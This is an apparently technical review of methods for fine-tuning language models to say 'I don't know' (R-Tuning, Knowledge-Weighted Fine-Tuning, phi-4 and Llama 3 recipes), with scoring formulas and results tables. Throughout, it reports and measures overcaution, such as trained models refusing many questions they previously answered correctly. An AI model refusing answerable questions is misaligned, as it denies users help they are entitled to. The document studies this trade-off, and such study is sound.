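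Raising the cut-off also changes which refusals count as truthful. Suppose the model refuses a question that it got right in eight samples out of ten. With a cut-off of 0.5, this is an over-refusal and lowers the truthful rate, but with a cut-off of 1.0, the refusal counts as truthful and raises the rate. Right answers count as truthful whatever the label, so under the stricter cut-off the model is scored as truthful whether it refuses such a question or answers it correctly. The truthful rate could therefore rise even if the model had learned nothing more about its own knowledge.

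Yang and colleagues measured over-refusal by comparing the trained model's replies with the answers it gave before training, so the definition of an over-refusal stayed the same at every cut-off. When they raised the cut-off, the model refused more of the questions it would have got wrong, but also more of those it used to get right. Even at 0.1, the lowest setting, their 13-billion-parameter model refused 9.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly and only 47.7% of those it could not answer.

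Developers can also leave the choice of cut-off until the model is in use. Cheng and colleagues combined the datasets from all ten cut-offs, added one containing only refusals, and put a confidence level at the start of each question to show which dataset it came from. Users can then ask the model for bold or cautious behaviour without retraining it. At the strictest of the ten cut-offs, the model reached a truthful rate of 75.9% on TriviaQA, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning. Its rate of 72.3% on Natural Questions was the highest of any trained model, but below the 75.4% for refusing every question.

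### Labels from another model

To check whether the labels need to come from the model being trained, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from two other seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Baichuan2.

| Source of the labels | Right answers | Justified refusals | Over-refusals | Wrong answers | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% | 74.8% |
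| Mistral | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan2 | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% | 61.9% |

The truthful rate fell by 6 points with Mistral's labels and by 13 with Baichuan2's. But those two datasets also contained more refusals, and a model trained on more refusals will refuse more often, whichever model the labels describe. A cleaner test would have given all three datasets the same share of refusals.

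The figures still offer some support for using a model's own labels. With Baichuan2's labels, the model answered only about a tenth of the questions, with 84% accuracy, hardly better than the 83% it had when it answered a third. Accuracy should have risen more if the model had been answering the questions it was most likely to get right.

### The balance of known and unknown questions

The share of refusals in the training set acts like a second cut-off. Suppose 25% of the available questions are unknown, and the developers balance the set by including each unknown question three times. This triples the odds that a given type of question is paired with a refusal. If the model refuses whenever a refusal looks more likely than an answer, it will now refuse questions that had more than a 25% chance of being unknown in the original data, instead of more than 50%.

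Yang and colleagues balanced their question pool so that the model would refuse "neither too frequently nor too infrequently". They used one answer per question to balance the pool, but ten to set the training targets. Many questions that the model got wrong the first time had a right answer among the ten, so they counted as known. Yang and colleagues estimate that the model did not know the answer to about 25% of the questions, so the training set held roughly three answers for every refusal.

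Cheng and colleagues let the cut-off determine the share of refusals, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of stricter labels from the effect of more refusals. Separating the two would require varying the cut-off while holding that share fixed.

### How to word the refusal

Most research datasets use one fixed sentence for refusals. *GRAIT* (2025) uses only "I don't know", while Yang and colleagues add an apology. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the Idk method to models that answer questions about images. Its refusal combines an apology, a statement that the question is beyond the model's knowledge, and "I don't know the answer".

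A fixed refusal sentence is easy to detect only if the model reproduces it exactly. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO alone sometimes garbled the sentence, so they added a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and the truthful rate rose from 66.1% to 77.9%. Some of that gain may come from refusals becoming easier to detect, because a program that searches for the exact sentence counts a reworded refusal as a wrong answer. On ALCUNA, they had to search for a shorter phrase because the DPO model had started to paraphrase the refusal.

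The wording can also make the refusal inaccurate. Under the all-ten rule, a model that gets a question right nine times out of ten is still trained to say, in Cheng and colleagues' wording, that it is not sure and that the answer is beyond its knowledge. The first claim is fair, but the second is plainly false.

The harder problem is which questions the refusal will spread to, and varying the wording does not solve it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used ten refusal templates in a test that paired 1,000 wrong answers with refusals and left 1,000 right answers unchanged. When the training errors had no connection to anything the model knew about the subject, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions that produced errors of that type. Refusals generalised poorly when the errors drew on real associations, such as answering "Chicago" when asked where the 1904 Olympics were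 held, because the Games were originally due to take place there. A cut-off based on accuracy gives both types of error the same label.

### How developers have used the method

Meta used a version of relabelling when training its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states the principle that later training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add new facts. Meta had Llama 3 write factual questions about passages from the pre-training data, one for each passage, rather than taking questions from a trivia dataset. Llama 3 then answered each question several times without the passage. Llama 3 also judged the answers, checking whether each was correct against the passage and rating how informative it was. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training target.

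The informativeness check limits refusals to cases where the model makes confident claims, since vague replies and existing refusals do not need correcting. Using pre-training passages also means the model has at least seen the fact. But the passages can be wrong or contradict one another, so Meta added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where this often happens. The report does not give the number of samples, a numerical cut-off or a separate measurement of the step's effect, so the step's implied penalty is unclear. "Consistently wrong" suggests a lenient rule, close to "no correct sample".

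*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) instead counts a question as answerable if the fact appears in the pre-training data. Suppose the model has seen that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Games but never produces the answer. Meta's procedure would teach it to refuse, but under this definition the refusal would be a failure. One reason to prefer sampling, given by Yang and colleagues, is that models do not memorise all their training data, so a model may be unable to use a fact that appears there.

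According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model phi-4 almost never answered "I don't know" before this training, and would make up an answer when asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player. Microsoft ran phi-4 several times on questions from sources such as TriviaQA. For supervised fine-tuning, Microsoft used a correct answer as the target where the model was usually right and a refusal where it was usually wrong. "Usually" suggests a cut-off near one half, which implies that a wrong answer loses about as much as a right answer gains.

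The preference stage did not need a cut-off. Its preference pairs favoured a correct answer over a refusal if phi-4 sometimes got the question right, and a refusal over a wrong answer if it sometimes got the question wrong. Most borderline questions therefore produced both kinds of pair, which together rank a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. The pairs used only the first five tokens of each reply, which determine whether the model answers or refuses.

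GPT-4o wrote a separate refusal for each question and could include related facts that phi-4 might know. It also altered the questions to make them impossible to answer, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with an invented Edgar Greenwood in a question about crossing the Atlantic. The altered questions all received refusals, so there was no need to sample answers to them. But they teach phi-4 to notice a false or obscure premise, which is a different skill from recognising a gap in its own knowledge.

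Data on hallucination and safety made up only 1–5% of each of phi-4's preference stages. As training progressed, phi-4 attempted fewer of the questions in SimpleQA, most of which it could not answer. Its official score nevertheless fell from 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0 at the end. Microsoft illustrates the problem with a model that goes from 6% right and 94% wrong to 3% right, 3% wrong and 94% refusals. The official score drops slightly, but the second model is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a thirtieth of the credit for a right one. Phi-4 still sometimes made up a biography when asked "Who is X?" with a plausible name.

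### Applying a cut-off to single claims

A long answer can mix facts the model can recall with facts it can't, so a single label for the whole question loses information. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split 3,468 human-written answers into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model, could recall each one. A second model wrote five questions about each claim, and Qwen answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. The second model then removed the unknown claims from the answer, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

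The rule's strictness depends on how the model fails. If the model recalls a claim with the same probability each time and its failures are all vague or irrelevant, the claim has an even chance of surviving when that probability is about 17%. If every failure contradicts the claim, the figure rises to about 71%. These probabilities correspond to penalties of 0.2 and 2.4 true claims for each false one. The rule is therefore strictest when the model confidently invents answers, much like Meta's check for informativeness.

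This rule kept 79% of the claims that required knowledge. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on the edited answers and compared it with a version trained on the originals. They asked both models for biographies of 500 people and, in a test called WildHalu, for descriptions of 500 real-world entities.

| Test | Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
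| Biographies | original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | edited | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu | original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | edited | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

With the edited answers, the model made about 7,000 fewer unsupported claims on biographies, but also 2,500 fewer supported ones. This is a net benefit if a false claim does more than about 0.36 times as much harm as a true one does good. On WildHalu, the model made 1,300 fewer unsupported claims and about 1,900 fewer supported ones, so the ratio would have to be above about 1.5. The same cut-off suits the biographies, where the model knew little, much better than WildHalu, where it knew more and refused some well-known subjects that it could have described.

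## Writing targets for questions the model sometimes gets right

Models answer many questions correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, a small Llama model did this on 40% of the HaluEval training questions when given five tries at each. A cut-off sorts these questions into known and unknown, but developers still have to decide what the target should be and what to do with the wrong answers.

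### The Olympics question under each recipe

The model got the 1904 Olympics question right in three of ten samples, so the question counts as known with a cut-off of 0.1. Each recipe turns those ten samples into the following training examples.

| Recipe | Examples | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one correct sample | 1 | "St. Louis" |
| Substitution | 10 | "St. Louis" ten times |
| Per-sample relabelling | 10 | "St. Louis" three times, "I don't know" seven times |
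| Confidence before the answer | 1 | "I'm about 30% confident, and the answer is St. Louis" |
| "Unsure" after the answer | 1 | "St. Louis. I am unsure" |
| IDK token and weighting | 1 | "St. Louis", at 4/11 of full weight |
| Drop the question | 0 | none |

The "unsure" example assumes that the developers graded only one answer and that it was wrong, which happens seven times in ten. The IDK token, a single added symbol meaning "I don't know", is missing here because that recipe uses it only for questions with no correct sampled answer.

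The pseudocode below covers all seven recipes. `add` puts a question and its target in the training set, and `pick` chooses one item at random.

```
for question, gold in questions:
    samples = ten answers from the model
    right   = the samples that match gold
    p       = len(right) / 10

    if recipe == "unsure after":
        if first sample in right: add(question, gold + "I am sure")
        else:                     add(question, gold + "I am unsure")

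    elif recipe == "IDK and weighting":
        target = gold + IDK if p == 0 else gold
        add(question, target, weight = (10*p + 1) / 11)

    elif recipe == "per-sample":
        for s in samples: add(question, s if s in right else REFUSAL)

    elif recipe == "drop":
        if p == 0:          add(question, REFUSAL)
        if p >= keep_level: add(question, pick(right))

    elif p < cutoff:
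        add(question, REFUSAL)

    elif recipe == "keep one":
        add(question, pick(right))

    elif recipe == "confidence before":
        add(question, confidence_phrase(p) + pick(right))

    elif recipe == "substitution":
        for s in samples: add(question, s if s in right else gold)
```

Per-sample relabelling gives the model conflicting targets for the same question, and the training loss determines how it resolves them. Let f be the share of a question's targets that are answers, and a the probability that the trained model answers instead of refusing. The part of the loss that depends on a is

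−f ln a − (1 − f) ln(1 − a),

which is lowest at a = f. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore answer the Olympics question 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature zero it would always refuse, because a refusal is the likelier reply. So per-sample relabelling has a cut-off of one half built in, although nobody sets it, and this treats a wrong answer as costing as much as a right answer is worth. Developers can change the cut-off later by reading the probability of a refusal and picking a different threshold.

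Per-sample relabelling also works better with few samples per question. Among questions that the model gets right 5% of the time, the "keep one" recipe with ten samples assigns a refusal to about 60% and an answer to the other 40%. With per-sample relabelling, about 95% of the targets for these questions are refusals, which matches how often the model fails.

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before each conversation.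 With any training recipe, developers should test the model both with and without the instruction.

### Yang and colleagues' three recipes

Yang and colleagues compared three recipes on the same 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten samples each:

- *Absolute* keeps one correct sample if the expected accuracy is at least 0.1 and writes a refusal otherwise.
- *Confidence* has the same cut-off and the same refusals, but puts a statement of confidence before each answer. Confidence-Num uses a percentage, and Confidence-Verb uses a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this".
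- *Multisample* is per-sample relabelling, which turns 8,000 questions into 80,000 examples.

In the Confidence examples, the answer after the statement is always correct, so the model sees "30% confident" only in front of right answers. The figure describes how often the model was right before training.

To score the results, they compared each model's replies before and after training. Each test question falls into one of nine groups:

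| After training | Right before | Wrong before | Refused before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | N1 | N2 | N3 |
| Wrong | N4 | N5 | N6 |
| Refused | N7 | N8 | N9 |

The three scores are

prudence = (N8 + N9) / (N5 + N6 + N8 + N9),

over-conservativeness = N7 / (N1 + N4 + N7),

honesty = ½ (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

Prudence is the share of questions that the trained model refuses, out of those that the original model got wrong and the trained model still does not get right. Over-conservativeness is the share that the trained model refuses out of those that the original model got right. Suppose the original model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After training, it refuses 7 of those 70. Of the other 30, it refuses 16 and gets 2 right. Its prudence is 16/28, or 57%, its over-conservativeness is 7/70, or 10%, and its honesty score is about 74%.

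A model that refuses nothing scores 0% on both measures and one that refuses everything scores 100% on both, but either way the honesty score is 50%. Refusing at random also gives about 50%, so only the amount above 50% shows any ability to tell the questions apart.

These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA, in percent. Accuracy here includes replies that give the right answer but also contain a refusal phrase.

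| Recipe | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that allows refusal | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 2, so the gaps between recipes are now more useful than the scores themselves, which are only of historical interest. Confidence-Verb refused far more of the questions the original model got wrong than Absolute did, although the two recipes train on the same refusals and differ only in how they word the answers to known questions. Training the model to grade its confidence on known questions may have helped it recognise unknown ones.

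Multisample has the highest honesty score but also the most over-refusal. This would be expected from its built-in cut-off of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the others. It also had ten times as many training examples, which may account for some of the difference.

Whether Multisample is the best method depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with Confidence-Verb, it refused 5.2 percentage points more of the questions the original model got right, which make up 74% of the test, and 8.8 points more of the remaining 26%. Per 100 questions, that is 3.8 more that the original model got right and at most 2.3 more that it got wrong. The extra refusals are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The honesty score doesn't reflect this trade-off, because it averages percentages from two groups of different sizes. On this test, refusing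 one more question the model would get wrong raises the score about as much as refusing 2.8 more it would get right lowers it.

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on three other sets of questions. Non-AmbigQA contains Google searches that have one clear answer. PUQA has 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have seen, and PKQA has 1,000 easy questions that it should be able to answer.

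| Recipe | Prudence, Non-AmbigQA | Over-conservativeness, Non-AmbigQA | Honesty, Non-AmbigQA | Prudence, PUQA | Over-conservativeness, PKQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows refusal | 19.8 | 5.0 | 57.4 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| Absolute | 31.0 | 11.3 | 59.9 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| Confidence-Num | 47.3 | 12.2 | 67.5 | 87.3 | 5.1 |
| Confidence-Verb | 51.1 | 13.6 | 68.7 | 79.9 | 3.6 |
| Multisample | 64.7 | 24.4 | 70.2 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

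Absolute transferred worst of the trained recipes, and on Non-AmbigQA it was barely better than the prompt. Multisample again had the highest honesty score, but it refused almost a quarter of the Non-AmbigQA questions that the original model got right. The Confidence recipes refused most PUQA questions and few PKQA questions, though a model could score well on both just by refusing questions about papers and answering easy trivia.

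### R-Tuning's "I am unsure"

Zhang and colleagues had less information about each question because their main method, R-Tuning, grades only one answer to it. Every target contains the gold answer, followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The target ends with "I am sure" if the graded answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model is therefore trained to give the correct answer even to questions it got wrong.

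At test time, the model answers first, and a program then adds the same question and reads the probability that the model will continue with "sure". Combining this with the probability of the answer itself gives a confidence value. To score these values, Zhang and colleagues sorted all the answers from most to least confident and computed the *average precision*,

AP = Σ (R(k) − R(k−1)) P(k),

where P(k) is the share of the k most confident answers that are right, and R(k) is the share of all right answers that are among them. Suppose a model gives four answers and, in order of confidence, they are right, right, wrong and right. The values of P at the three right answers are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. If the wrong answer had come first, it would be 0.64.

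Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it does not measure calibration. If the four values are 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, the model is overconfident, since only three of the answers are right. If they are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is underconfident. The average precision is 0.92 in both cases. It also rises with accuracy, because a model that ranks its answers at random will score roughly its accuracy.

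Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on gold answers, using three early Llama-type models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On ParaRel and MMLU, R-Tuning had the higher average precision in ten of twelve comparisons, but the gains varied widely. On familiar MMLU subjects, the 13-billion model's average precision was 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9% with R-Tuning. On familiar types of ParaRel question, no model gained as much as half a percentage point. The smallest model scored about 25% on MMLU with either method, the same as random guesses in random order.

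The largest ParaRel gain, from 64.1% to 77.3% on unfamiliar types of question, partly reflects a weak baseline. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 14 points below the 7-billion-parameter one on that test, and the smaller model did better without R-Tuning than with it.

The R-Tuning paper also trained each model on five datasets at once and tested it on those five and HaluEval. The method raised the average over the six datasets for all three model sizes, from 71.7% to 76.0% for the largest but by only 0.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. That model gained 16 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but lost about 10 on MMLU and 10 on WiCE, which asks whether evidence supports a claim.

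R-Tuning greatly increased refusals on questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. The 13-billion-parameter R-Tuning model declined to answer 96% of the questions in one such set, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a general skill that carries over between tasks. However, these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* later applied R-Tuning to a newer Llama model and tested it on both answerable and unanswerable questions. On NEC, a set of questions about things that may or may not exist, the model marked all the unanswerable questions as unsure, but also 94% of the answerable ones.

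### Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning

Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, the method introduced in that paper, uses the expected accuracy of each question to decide how much the question should count in training. The target is the gold answer, with an IDK token added at the end only if all five samples were wrong. The training loss is

L = −(1/NM) Σ wᵢ Σ log p(token),

where N is the number of examples, M is the number of tokens in each target, and wᵢ is the weight of example i. With S samples and expected accuracy KS, the weight is

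w = (S × KS + 1) / (S + 1).

With five samples, a question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. The Olympics question, with ten samples, would have a weight of (3 + 1)/11, or 0.36. The model therefore learns most from answers it already knows and much less from unfamiliar ones.

The researchers compared the standard weights with equal weights and with reversed weights that favour unfamiliar questions. On HaluEval, the model added the IDK token to 11% of its right answers with the standard weights, 22% with equal weights and 26% with reversed ones. But the weights also change how much training the token gets. Questions with no correct sample make up 48% of the HaluEval training set, but they account for 19% of the total weight under the standard scheme and 65% under the reversed one. The standard scheme may therefore work largely by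 training the model less on "I don't know", much as a training set with fewer refusals would.

The comparison with R-Tuning has a similar problem. R-Tuning adds the token whenever a single sampled answer is wrong, so a question has an even chance of getting it when the model's accuracy is 50%. Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning adds it only when all five sampled answers are wrong, which puts the even chance at an accuracy of 13%. R-Tuning's rule implies a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning's implies a penalty of 0.15. As expected, R-Tuning used the token far more. On HaluEval it marked 50% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, while Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning marked 11% and 56%.

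The published rates are enough to work out how many answers each model gave without an IDK token. All figures in the table are percentages of test questions, and the "token only" figures are approximate.

| Method | Right, HaluEval | Wrong, HaluEval | Right, MedQA | Wrong, MedQA | Right, SciQ | Wrong, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31 | 69 | 20 | 80 | 63 | 37 |
| R-Tuning | 15 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 36 | 9 |
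| Knowledge-Weighted, token after answer | 26 | 31 | 15 | 40 | 60 | 29 |
| Knowledge-Weighted, token before answer | 22 | 16 | 9 | 20 | 53 | 19 |
| Knowledge-Weighted, token only | 21 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 53 | 19 |

Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning, with the token after the answer, is clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning. It loses few right answers and removes many unmarked errors, which is a net gain on all three datasets if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.3. It is better than R-Tuning only if the penalty is below about 0.5 on HaluEval, 0.3 on MedQA and 1.2 on SciQ.

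The paper reports a much larger advantage because of how it scores the models. Let a be the share of replies that are right and marked, b the share that are wrong and marked, and c the share that are right and unmarked. The score multiplies c + αb by c − αa and averages the product over values of α from 0 to 1, which comes to

c² + c(b − a)/2 − ab/3.

By this score, Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning gets 11.3 on HaluEval, 4.3 on MedQA and 38.1 on SciQ, against 2.7, −2.0 and 9.9 for R-Tuning. The paper gives no scores for ordinary fine-tuning, but a model that never uses the token scores c², which is about 9.6, 4.2 and 39.3 with the accuracies in the table. Such a model would beat Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning on SciQ, so the score is a poor measure of whether a model uses the token where it should.

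Neither method transferred well to SelfAware, a set that mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones. The Knowledge-Weighted model added the token to 42% of the answerable questions and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. It may not have known the answers to some of the answerable questions, but that doesn't explain why it marked so few unanswerable ones. On two other mixed sets, it marked 67% of the unanswerable questions and 47–50% of the answerable ones.

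### After the answer, before it or in its place

Both groups preferred to keep the answer and add a marker to it. Zhang and colleagues argue that replacing a gold answer with a refusal throws away a correct label, and that if a model only answers or refuses, its answers can't be ranked by how sure it is. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes other recent methods that train a model to add "sure" or "unsure" to each answer so that it can reject the doubtful ones.

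The first reason mattered in R-Tuning's experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that replaced the gold answer with a refusal. On familiar types of ParaRel question, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so it answered 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly. With ordinary fine-tuning, it got 67% right and 33% wrong. The refusals removed about one right answer for every wrong one. The labels described the pre-trained model, whose accuracy was 42%, but fine-tuning on gold answers raised accuracy by 25 points. Many of the refusals were for questions the model could have learned to answer.

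That is probably a special case. ParaRel contains the same few kinds of question about many people and places, so a model can learn patterns from the gold answers. Facts such as the host of the 1904 Games offer little to generalise from.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares the three positions directly and concludes that placing the token after the answer works best. The paper's explanation is that the token's probability then stays near zero until the end of the reply, so the model can use its whole answer to decide whether to produce the token, whereas with the token first it has to decide before writing anything.

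The paper's accuracy figures exaggerate the difference between the two targets. Accuracy on HaluEval was 29.8% with the token after the answer and 21.2% with the token alone, but the first figure includes right answers that the model marked as unknown. Without those, the gap falls from 8.6 points to 5.2. The token-only model also gave fewer unmarked wrong answers, 16% against 31%. It scores higher on HaluEval and MedQA if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.35, and on SciQ if it is above about 0.75.

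The token's position also affects how often the model uses it. On HaluEval and SciQ, the model that puts the token before the answer and the model that replaces the answer with it gave almost the same numbers of unmarked right and wrong answers. Both decide at the first word whether to use the token, and both use it more often than the model that puts it after the answer. A fair test would adjust the thresholds so that all three models used the token equally often, then compare which answers they marked.

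The token after the answer still has a practical advantage, because the user can see a tentative answer and a developer can block the token to get an ordinary model. Training with it lowers average accuracy over the three sets a little, from 38.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 37.0%. When the researchers kept the weights but left out the token, accuracy rose to 39.2%.

### Dropping what the model doesn't know

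Developers can also leave a mixed question out of the training set. This avoids training the model to give an answer it rarely produces, or to refuse a question it sometimes gets right. The same paper tested a method called FT-TOP, which trains only on questions the model already answers correctly. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on HaluEval, 3.2 lower on MedQA and 1.2 higher on SciQ. The training set had no refusals, so the model never learned to refuse.

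Dropping works better inside long answers, where the rest of the answer remains. Becker and colleagues tested UNIT-cut, which deletes a claim from a human-written answer if the model assigns it a low probability. On biographies, the share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% to 45%. The trained model made about 2,900 fewer unsupported claims and only 18 fewer supported ones. It refused just 3 of the 500 requests, so the gains did not come from refusals. Their own recall test removed more errors, but it also removed about half of the supported claims.

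They also tested whether a model's own answers make safer targets than human ones, and found that the model's answers were safer only after checking. Training on the model's unchecked answers left the share of supported claims at 34%, slightly worse than training on human answers. When they checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, the share rose to 42%.

### Which recipe suits which use

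Keeping one correct sample is the simplest method, and it lets the developer set the cut-off directly. But it gives a question the model gets right three times in ten the same kind of target as one it always gets right. That loss of detail may be why Absolute transferred poorly in Yang and colleagues' tests.

A stated confidence keeps the detail and lets the user decide whether to trust the answer. Among the recipes Yang and colleagues compared, it has the best evidence for use in a general assistant, because Confidence-Verb training left accuracy almost unchanged and the trained model still refused more than half of the questions the original model got wrong. But the stated confidence is only useful if it is accurate, and people may ignore it.

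Per-sample relabelling suits developers who expect wrong answers to be harmful, or who want to adjust the threshold after training. It will not catch every kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports a refusal rate of only 33% on new questions for errors based on real associations, such as "Chicago".

A marker after the answer makes most sense when software processes the model's output before the user sees it, because the software can hide the marked answers, look them up or pass them to a person. Dropping a question is reasonable when its label is doubtful, for instance because the gold answer looks wrong or only a few samples are available.

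Substitution turns all ten samples into training examples with correct targets, and the model keeps answering questions it can sometimes get right. But it also removes the only evidence in the data that the model usually answers "Chicago".

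## How substituted correct answers affect hallucination and calibration

A developer who replaces "Chicago" with "St. Louis" can copy the correct answer from the model's own samples or use the gold answer that came with the question. The model gave "St. Louis" in three of its ten samples, so the developer can copy one of those over the seven wrong answers. If all ten samples had been wrong, the developer would have to use the gold answer. The same target can affect the model differently in the two cases.

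Fine-tuning on a correct answer from the model's own samples raises the probability of an answer it already gives 30% of the time. If the model has never produced the correct answer, training on it may instead teach the model to answer without knowledge, as Goldberg warned. The model would then name a plausible city whenever someone asks about a host city, and many of those cities would be wrong.

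Drawing more samples makes it less likely that the developer will need the gold answer, because rare correct answers have more chances to appear.

### Training on facts the model partly knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, compared training data that a model knew to different degrees. They sampled 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a pre-trained Google model, taking one answer at temperature 0 and sixteen at 0.5 for each of ten prompts. They used these answers to sort the questions into four groups, then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers to one group at a time, using training sets of the same size.

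The first two columns of figures give accuracy on all test questions. "Early stopping" means ending training when accuracy on separate validation questions peaks, which happened after five to ten passes through the data. The last column covers only the test questions that the original model always got right.

| Before training, the model got these questions right | Early stopping | After 50 passes | Facts it always knew, after 50 passes |
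|---|---|---|---|
| with every prompt at temperature zero | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| with some prompts at temperature zero | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| only at temperature 0.5 | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Correct answers that the model sometimes ranked first were the best training data, better even than answers it always got right. Correct answers that appeared only at the higher temperature did harm after long enough training, and the model got about a quarter of its best-known facts wrong. "St. Louis" may be such an answer, because the model's most likely answer is "Chicago". Copying a correct answer from the model's own samples is therefore safer than using a gold answer it never gave, but it can still do harm.

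In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown questions in different proportions. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly. With early stopping it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on the test than a model trained without them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

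accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

Learning unknown answers lowered the model's accuracy by roughly as much as learning an equal number of known answers raised it. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were missing from the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation, which suggests that it had picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge.

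Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how such a habit could form. If a model cannot learn each unfamiliar answer separately, it can still lower its loss with a "blind guess", a single distribution of replies that fits the unfamiliar examples best on average. They tested this on MMLU by varying which options were correct in the training data. One Llama 2 model trained on questions whose correct options were spread evenly from A to D. Another trained on data in which the correct option for unfamiliar questions was always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread across all four options, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

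Kang and colleagues also trained three models on TriviaQA. As questions became less familiar, the model trained only on gold answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained to refuse unfamiliar questions refused more often. The third model was trained on just as many refusals, but for randomly chosen questions, and its replies did not vary with familiarity. Training on refusals therefore works only if they are attached to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues' explanation applies to entirely unfamiliar questions, and they leave open what happens with partly familiar ones, such as the Olympics question.

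### Interference between similar facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for the loss of known facts. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed high.

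Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million of these facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. If the model had only been learning to answer without knowledge, both should have done similar damage. The researchers conclude that learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things, so a model taught that Bergadena is in Greece may start to place Milan there too.

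This is good evidence that Schulman's account doesn't explain forgotten facts. It is weaker evidence against his main claim, that gold answers make a model guess more on questions it could never answer, because the model could originally answer all the test questions. Kang and colleagues' results still support that claim.

Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the forgetting with *self-distillation*, in which developers keep a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalise the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. The 15-point loss shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many of the new facts. Developers can therefore use gold answers and protect what the model already knows, but they still have to teach it when to refuse.

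### Gold answers compared with refusals

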